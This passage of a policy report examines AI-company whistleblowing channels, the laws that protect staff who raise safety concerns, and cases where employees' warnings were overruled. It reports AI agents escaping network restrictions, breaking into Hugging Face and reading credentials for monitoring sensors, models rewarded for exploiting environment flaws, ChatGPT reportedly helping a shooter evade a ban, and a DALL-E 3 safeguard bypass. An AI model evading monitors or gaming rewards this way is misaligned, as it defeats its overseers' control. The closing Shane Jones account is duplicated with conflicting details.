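### What Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI disclose

Much of what outsiders know about the other developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reads their public documents and sends them a questionnaire. Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic answered its questions on whistleblowing in 2025.

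Google told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy is public, pointing to the Google Code of Conduct, and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. The institute did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy. Google says its staff can report breaches of its safety framework, credible safety concerns that involve no rule violation, pressure to suppress such concerns, and misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public. OpenAI reported covering all of these except the last. Google DeepMind's researchers may therefore have one of the broadest channels in the industry, but people outside the company cannot read the internal policies that would confirm this.

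xAI gave the narrowest answer. It said that its policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. Koch mentioned a frontier company, which he didn't name, whose monitoring for misuse was broken for about three to four weeks after a major release. If something like this happened at xAI and broke no law, an employee who noticed it would seem to have no formal grounds for a report. When the Future of Life Institute asked in July 2025 why xAI keeps its policy private, the company answered that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". Any employer could say the same.

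Meta's code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the Future of Life Institute could not find publicly available. The code describes reporting channels, explains how Meta investigates, and forbids retaliation. Meta also has a hotline with a public web page.

Microsoft is harder to place, because neither the institute's comparison nor AIWI's count of six developers includes it.

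The table shows what the four other companies have disclosed. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from their own answers, and a dash marks a point left unresolved in the institute's comparison.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and directors; apparently also research partners and outside testers | Employees and the extended workforce | Employees | Employees |
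| What counts | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of law or of the safety framework; other credible safety concerns | — | Breaches of law |
| Who receives it | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Apparently compliance, legal, HR or a director, among others | A hotline, among others | Apparently a manager, HR or the legal department |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | — | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |
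| Route to the board | Quarterly updates; prompt notice of serious substantiated reports | Apparently direct | — | Apparently none |
| Not public | Policies on other misconduct | Internal whistleblowing policies | The Whistleblower and Complaint Policy | The whole policy |

All four companies that answered the questionnaire also chose its strongest option, saying that their investigators can open a case against senior management without approval and can hire outside experts. It is hard to give these answers much weight, since AIWI read OpenAI's entire policy and still couldn't tell how independent its Compliance team is, and xAI has published no policy to check its answer against.

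### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI has been trying to get these documents published since July 2025, when it launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 people and organisations signed on, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig.

The campaign asks first for the policies and then for figures on how the channels perform: how many reports come in, how many are anonymous, how often the people who made them suffer retaliation, and whether they were satisfied with the process. The figures matter more because a policy can look excellent and go unused. A high share of anonymous reports may mean that staff don't trust the promise against retaliation.

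One AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name it because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish.

Anthropic published its policy in December, and AIWI praised it as the first company to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise may be a little generous, since California had enacted a law with whistleblower protections for AI staff less than three months earlier. Anthropic had supported the law. OpenAI replaced its policy in January, and The Information suggested that the two companies' actions could push others to follow.

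Anthropic has also gone furthest towards the second request. It has committed to monitoring its compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews. As part of a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, it once shared some information on how staff use the channel. When AIWI wrote in December 2025, no frontier developer was publishing such figures regularly.

### What the outside ratings measure

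*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It scores twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with the relevant quotation, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

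The governance results, which cover decision-making, internal challenge, audit and risk culture, are the most relevant to dissent. The median company scored 20%, but a company that copied the group's best practices would have scored 75%. This gap was wider than in any other area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from other industries, while some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, weak internal checks are harder to excuse than weak risk forecasts, because a developer can give dissenting employees a route to the board without a scientific breakthrough.

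Stelling and colleagues also looked for an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Companies get credit for writing the post into their frameworks, but a reader of Anthropic's framework can't tell whether its officer can deal fairly with a complaint about one of his own decisions. The researchers acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that a company's practice may be better or worse than its documents. Their ranking also predates Anthropic's rewrite.

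AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* looked specifically at reporting channels, using seven developers' public disclosures. It found that the channels vary widely in which concerns they cover, how they protect staff from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are. Because AIWI relied on disclosures, a developer with a good but undisclosed system could look worse than it is. The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire could make developers look better than they are, because companies describe their own systems and have an incentive to describe them favorably. None of these ratings draws on what happened to people who filed reports.

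### Do insiders know and trust their channels?

AIWI has also surveyed the companies' staff. Koch described early results in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, while the survey was still running. AIWI sent a separate survey link for each company through its network and to people it approached directly, and later publicly called for responses. It collected no names or contact details.

According to Koch, 55% of respondents worked at companies that claimed to have an internal whistleblowing policy, but these respondents did not know that it existed or where to find it. The vast majority had received no training on it. Some were unsure whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. None were confident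 that the government would understand a report and act on it.

Koch did not say how many people had answered when he gave these figures, so they deserve caution. A result of 55% could mean 11 people out of 20. The respondents were also people whom a whistleblowing group could reach and who chose to reply. This probably overstates distrust, since contented employees have little reason to fill in such a survey. It may also overstate awareness, because if people in touch with AIWI couldn't find their employer's policy, their colleagues are unlikely to have done better.

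The survey also predates the policies that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish, which have probably made the rules easier to find. Koch noticed some differences between companies even then.

AIWI also interviewed about 170 governance researchers and some company insiders, though Koch did not say how many were insiders. He reported that one insider, whose words AIWI paraphrased to protect the person, expected using the official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A ban on retaliation does little for someone with this fear, because subtle retaliation is hard to prove.

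Koch thinks companies have given their staff few reasons to trust the channels. He said it is common practice elsewhere to tell employees how many concerns came in during the last quarter and what happened to them, but he was not aware of any frontier developer that did so. A company could do this without publishing anything.

AIWI has since invited staff at six developers, including Microsoft's AI division, to take an anonymous survey and has promised a report. It does not plan to rank the companies, so an employee may learn from the report how common the problem is but not whether her own company has it.

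## What protects a person who speaks up?

An employee who doesn't trust her company's reporting channel has to rely on her contract and the law for protection. Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee's contract put her at risk more than it protected her.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

That month Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI expected people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Many employers offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to reclaim pay from earlier years.

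Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and said so publicly, which helped expose the agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Koch runs AIWI, so the article comes from people who campaign for stronger laws.

The day after Piper's report, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from the occasional sales at which they could turn it into cash. The power to exclude them mattered because shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can't sell them. Some of the papers had Altman's signature, though that doesn't prove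 he had read the relevant pages.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep confidential information secret. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal and argue that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

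### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo among them, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't cover risks that were still legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

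- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism financially;
- to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

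The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let each employee judge when the other routes had failed, and a company can't recover a secret once it is out. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was crucial.

### Who can use California's law

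California addressed part of the letter with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026. Other companies have probably crossed SB 53's computing threshold with newer models since then. But companies seldom publish how much computing power a model required, so an employee may not be sure that the act applies to her employer.

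Under California's general whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, any employee may report what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, including SB 53. SB 53 lets only "covered employees" also report a danger that breaks no law. The Labor Code, as published by FindLaw, defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if this causes injury or financial loss.

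Nobody knows how many people that definition covers. LawAI thinks it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone with some responsibility for information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights. A narrower reading would cover only specialists in catastrophic risk. A court may eventually decide, but for now an employee who wants to report something has to guess whether they are protected.

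The danger she reports must also be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. The Labor Code defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

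LawAI points out that the definition of catastrophic risk has some odd results. It excludes a risk of 49 deaths and any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. If a model threatened hundreds of people through separate accidents at different times, an employee might be unable to report it as a catastrophic risk, because no single incident would be big enough. Researchers working on new models can rarely say how many people a failure would hurt, so the threshold may discourage some from reporting concerns that would meet it.

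### The channel, the updates and the remedies

Under the whistleblower section of California's act, as reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. Developers may not retaliate against her for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. LawAI is unsure whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, even when danger is imminent, so it leaves out the signatories' fourth request.

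Large frontier developers must also run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the investigation and on what they have done in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The quarterly briefing is probably the most valuable of these duties. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance can close a safety concern without telling the board, whereas the briefing must cover even reports that the company considers unfounded. But this section does not require a director who hears of the danger to act on it.

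Reports may not stay anonymous, either. LawAI notes that a company can more easily work out who wrote a report if it lets only covered employees use the channel, and the act doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. So someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if her manager identified and dismissed her.

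If she qualifies and the company retaliates, she can sue. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A court can award her legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. Before deciding whether to issue that order, it must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct.

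Shifting the burden of proof to the employer helps because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right. Making the company prove its reason would help in such a case, but most child-safety concerns fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. An employee in her position would therefore probably have to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

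Official penalties for retaliation are small. LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it took in $10,000 about every five seconds. A lawsuit is a much bigger threat, but the employee has to be willing to bring one.

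### Did lawmakers protect too few people?

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a San Francisco Public Press article, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments to the law narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The enacted version leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee. The outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation.

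LawAI criticises the narrower scope but also sets out a defence of it. People responsible for preventing critical incidents are usually well placed to judge a danger, so their reports should be better informed. The Attorney General's office has little expertise in AI, and a large number of second-hand reports could make the serious ones harder to identify. Other employees are still protected when they report illegal conduct.

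This is a reasonable argument for requiring good evidence, but not for protecting only people with certain job duties. An engineer who trains a model may see it escape a restriction before anyone on the safety team does. The requirement of reasonable cause already excludes rumours, and it could do the same if the protection covered engineers and contractors.

### European protection

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers more people than California's SB 53. It requires member states to protect people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over the report. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect relatives, which matters around San Francisco because spouses often both work in AI.

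Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from August 2, 2026. Employees can report internally or go straight to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Whoever receives the report must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer later takes action that harms the employee, it must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

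OpenAI's policy mentions the directive's protection for going public in connection with imminent danger. That protection also covers an employee who has already reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted something close to this, but under the directive a court can later decide whether the employee met the conditions.

The directive still covers only breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a reckless plan that is legal in California may breach EU law. Staff in the EU who reported such a plan could then rely on the directive. A colleague in California could send the AI Office the same evidence, but she would find it much harder to get a European court to protect her job in the US.

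### Petitions and US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 also forbids private employers to punish staff for acting together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without first making a formal demand. But the act excludes supervisors and managers, so a senior researcher who runs a team may have no claim.

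The group's purpose also has to relate to its members' interests as employees. Staff who petition for fairer equity terms, or against retaliation for safety reports, are probably well within the act's protection. Staff who ask their company to pause training because AI might kill everyone have a much weaker claim to protection, because their interest in surviving is one they have as human beings rather than as employees.

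Workers who publicly criticise their employer's product also risk dismissal for disloyalty. In *NLRB v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, technicians in a pay dispute with a television station handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to dismiss them. AI workers who publish a letter calling their employer's model dangerous are therefore likely to be better protected if they can explain in it how the danger affects their working conditions.

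The same act can limit exit agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer could not even offer its staff severance agreements with broad bans on criticism and disclosure. The board's majority changes with the presidency and often reverses earlier rulings, so a departing employee can't be sure this ruling will last.

### What a stock-exchange listing adds

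Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Going public gave its staff protections that employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft already had.

The main protection is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. It protects reports to a supervisor as well as to the authorities. An employee who suffers retaliation can win her job back with back pay, but she generally has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

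The board's audit committee must also have a procedure for confidential, anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic is a controlled company because its co-founders hold a majority of the vote. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its rules on independent directors, but not from having an audit committee. The complaint procedure gives staff another way to reach directors, though the committee does not have to treat a warning about a dangerous model as an accounting complaint.

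A safety concern becomes a securities matter if the company has misled investors about it. If Anthropic told shareholders that a safeguard worked when its executives knew it had failed, an engineer could report this to the SEC. The misstatement would have to be important to a reasonable investor, however, so one about a failure that threatened many lives but seemed unlikely to affect the share price might not qualify.

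The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds double back pay for employees who suffer retaliation after reporting to the SEC, and rewards of 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. The act and an SEC rule against agreements that impede such reports both apply to private companies as well. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive their right to rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

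A listing also makes it harder to silence former staff by excluding them from private share sales, since they will be able to sell on the open market. At Anthropic, most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, though employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. An employee who knows of a serious undisclosed incident could be committing insider trading by selling before the news comes out.

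### The bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protects people who report AI dangers from inside private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with supporters from both parties. It would protect someone who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger broke no law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this test to California's because it doesn't require a catastrophe. Congress has used the same test for decades in the law that protects federal employees.

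Under the bill S. 1792, an employee could tell Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, among others, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a third-party summary. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

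Sources disagree about the bill's coverage of contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists current and former independent contractors among those the bill would protect. Sayidali and colleagues treat contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

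Senator Chuck Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee in 2025. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It has a more realistic chance this year as part of the defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that lawmakers hoped to pass the defence bill by the end of December, but that the two chambers still disagreed over other provisions.

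Several broader AI bills are competing for lawmakers' attention. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes whistleblower protections. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that a draft Anthropic has shared with members of Congress does too. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Whistleblowers in California could then have fewer breaches of state law to report, even if the state's ban on retaliation survived. Their protection would depend largely on whether the federal provisions were as strong as the state's. By contrast, a revised outline for the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced, would generally leave states free to enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one.

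The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) found it unclear what the new majority would do about AI and thought the states might move faster. Grassley's bill has had Democratic co-sponsors from the start, so someone could easily reintroduce it.

### Three invented disclosures

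Three hypothetical employees of a large AI developer in San Francisco show how these laws would work in practice.

In the first case, a product engineer learns that a model has deceived the company's monitoring system during ordinary use, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services. On the sixteenth day, her manager tells her that nobody intends to report it. She can go to the Attorney General or to the Office of Emergency Services herself. Although she isn't responsible for safety, the general whistleblower law protects her because she is reporting a violation of a statute. It protects her even if she turns out to be wrong, provided she had reasonable cause. A contractor would probably not have this protection, and the engineer would lose much of it if she posted the story online.

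The second employee works on policy and finds that outside testers got four days with a new model, although the company has publicly promised them three weeks with each one. Her position depends on where the company made the promise. If it is in the safety framework that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow, the company has broken the law and she can report it as the engineer did. If it is in a separate voluntary policy, breaking it may be legal.

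She then has to look for a false statement. SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, so she could report the company if it told the public that the testers got their three weeks. If the company is listed and told investors the same, she may also have a securities claim. Both arguments become much weaker if the company admits that it cut the testing short. The company could also shorten the testing period in its framework before the launch, as long as it published the change and a justification. She would then have little protection except the company's promise not to retaliate.

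The third employee helps to make training runs faster. The executives plan to train a much more capable model before they can monitor it reliably, and they have described the plan honestly to everyone the law requires. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the model will escape and kill thousands of people. California's general law doesn't help her, because she can't point to a violation, and she probably isn't a covered employee. A colleague on the safety team who has read the same evidence could report the plan to the Attorney General if the colleague has reasonable cause to think the danger is specific and substantial, but it's unclear whether a 2% chance is enough.

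If the two of them organised a petition instead, labour law might not protect it. Under Grassley's bill, both could report the plan to Congress or the Justice Department without having to estimate whether it would kill more than 50 people. Even if they kept their jobs, the plan might not change. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

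## What happened when staff warned their leaders?

Laws against retaliation can protect an employee's job, but they don't require anyone to act on her warning. Outsiders can trace a few warnings from the people who gave them to the people who decided whether to act on them. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, and much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources who think their warnings deserved a better response.

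### The e-mails about monitoring

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees e-mailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report of September 29, 2026, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

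It is more accurate to say that the executives overruled the warning than that they ignored it, because they replied and gave the schedule as their reason.

Reporters saw messages themselves, so the evidence that the employees sent a warning is fairly good. The evidence for what happened next is weaker, since it comes from the employees, who were not authorised to speak. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its report discloses. The report does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security and that Altman was not closely involved, but this doesn't establish who answered these e-mails.

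Two employees also said that for months staff had raised concerns about how OpenAI tested its models and had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software it used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and recognises "a need to move faster". He added that it had slowed some AI development. In these remarks, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange of e-mails.

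Going to Compliance instead might not have helped the two employees, since the executives already knew about the poor monitoring. The employees could have made a good argument that nobody has sufficient information about a poorly monitored model, but it would have helped only if Compliance accepted it.

It is unclear whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack, because more alerts are of limited use if the people who receive them are slow to act. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), which summarises the company's technical report on the incident, says that a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised the June 27 alert and that responders decided it did not require them to stop the evaluation. There was a similar delay in September, when an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert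 after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Other evidence suggests the employees were right that the monitoring was inadequate. When OpenAI reviewed its records in September, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. The technical report also found that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models in training for exploiting flaws in their environment, which closer monitoring might have revealed sooner. The 956 secrets that the agents read inside OpenAI's own systems included credentials for sensors belonging to its monitoring tool. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". However, nobody has shown that fixing the monitoring would have stopped the attack.

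### Years of warnings about OpenAI's security

Other staff had worried for years about people stealing OpenAI's technology. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to a report NDTV carried in November 2026. The employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

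Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. Three of the sources added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (closed environments) where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had made them easier to break into.

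In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members later that year, after a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages and taken details about its GPT-4 model.

*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They did not tell law enforcement either, because they believed that the hacker had no link to a foreign government. OpenAI says it fixed the underlying problem.

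OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, who said this came after he raised security concerns with the board. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI was hacked, revealing internal secrets and raising national security concerns*, the company gave leaking as the reason. OpenAI maintains that the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns, and it disagrees with his description of its security. His memo reached the top of the company, but the 2026 policy does not guarantee that a safety concern will get that far.

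Reuters describes no single decision to reject the warnings. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, offered a general explanation on social media, saying that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain its models' weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

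Two later incidents seemed to prove the staff right, the first more convincingly. In July 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach the shared repository through them. This is close to what the staff had feared. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. Tighter control of the code would not have prevented that. But a court filing alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which better fits the complaint about wide access.

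OpenAI did not always welcome outsiders' warnings either. Stuckey wrote to Hacktron that it was "pretty sad" that its researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a security research nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's whole chat history on a compromised device. One of its researchers, Patrick Wardle, told the Times that the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Wardle's experience suggests that knowing the right people can matter more than using the official channel, which would put new or junior employees at a disadvantage.

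OpenAI has since put much more effort into security. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. In early November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced another internal security sprint. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI also more than quadrupled its rewards for finding critical flaws. The years of warnings may have contributed to these changes, but the timing suggests that the Hugging Face attack and the publicity contributed more.

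Tighter security also hinders dissent. Limiting employees to their own project's files helps prevent theft of the company's secrets, but it makes it harder for them to notice that another team is about to do something dangerous.

### The debate over the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees examined the messages. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing a report by The Wall Street Journal, says some saw a possible real threat and thought OpenAI should tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for involving the police. The company's leaders decided not to tell the authorities, and OpenAI banned the account.

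On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, according to the police. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company said it refers users to the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning.

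The Journal's account of the debate rests on anonymous sources, as Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* points out, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral. It has also defended its restraint, saying it has to weigh the chance of violence against users' privacy and the distress a police visit could cause someone who was never going to hurt anyone.

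The employees who wanted to call the police faced both their leaders' opposition and a rule that required an imminent threat. Almost eight months passed between the flagged messages and the attack, so the leaders may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. If so, the problem was the rule, which gave them no way to act on a serious threat with no known date. Changing it would affect every later case, not just the one account an employee was arguing about. None of these reports says whether anyone tried to change the rule in 2025.

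A referral might not have saved anyone. Police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. They might have treated a tip from OpenAI as another such concern, or it might have made them take the danger seriously.

The ban looks like a weak substitute. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found ChatGPT had given the attacker tips on avoiding another ban. OpenAI faces multiple lawsuits over the shooting. The Canadian government said the findings raised "serious questions". The investigation's author told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he was still trying to get answers from OpenAI.

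### Shane Jones at Microsoft

In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, told the company that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in its own products. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter on LinkedIn, under his own name, asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. By his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to take the letter down, and he did.

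Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, told the company that he had found a way to bypass the safeguards on OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. In January 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had looked into his report and that his technique did not get past their safety systems.

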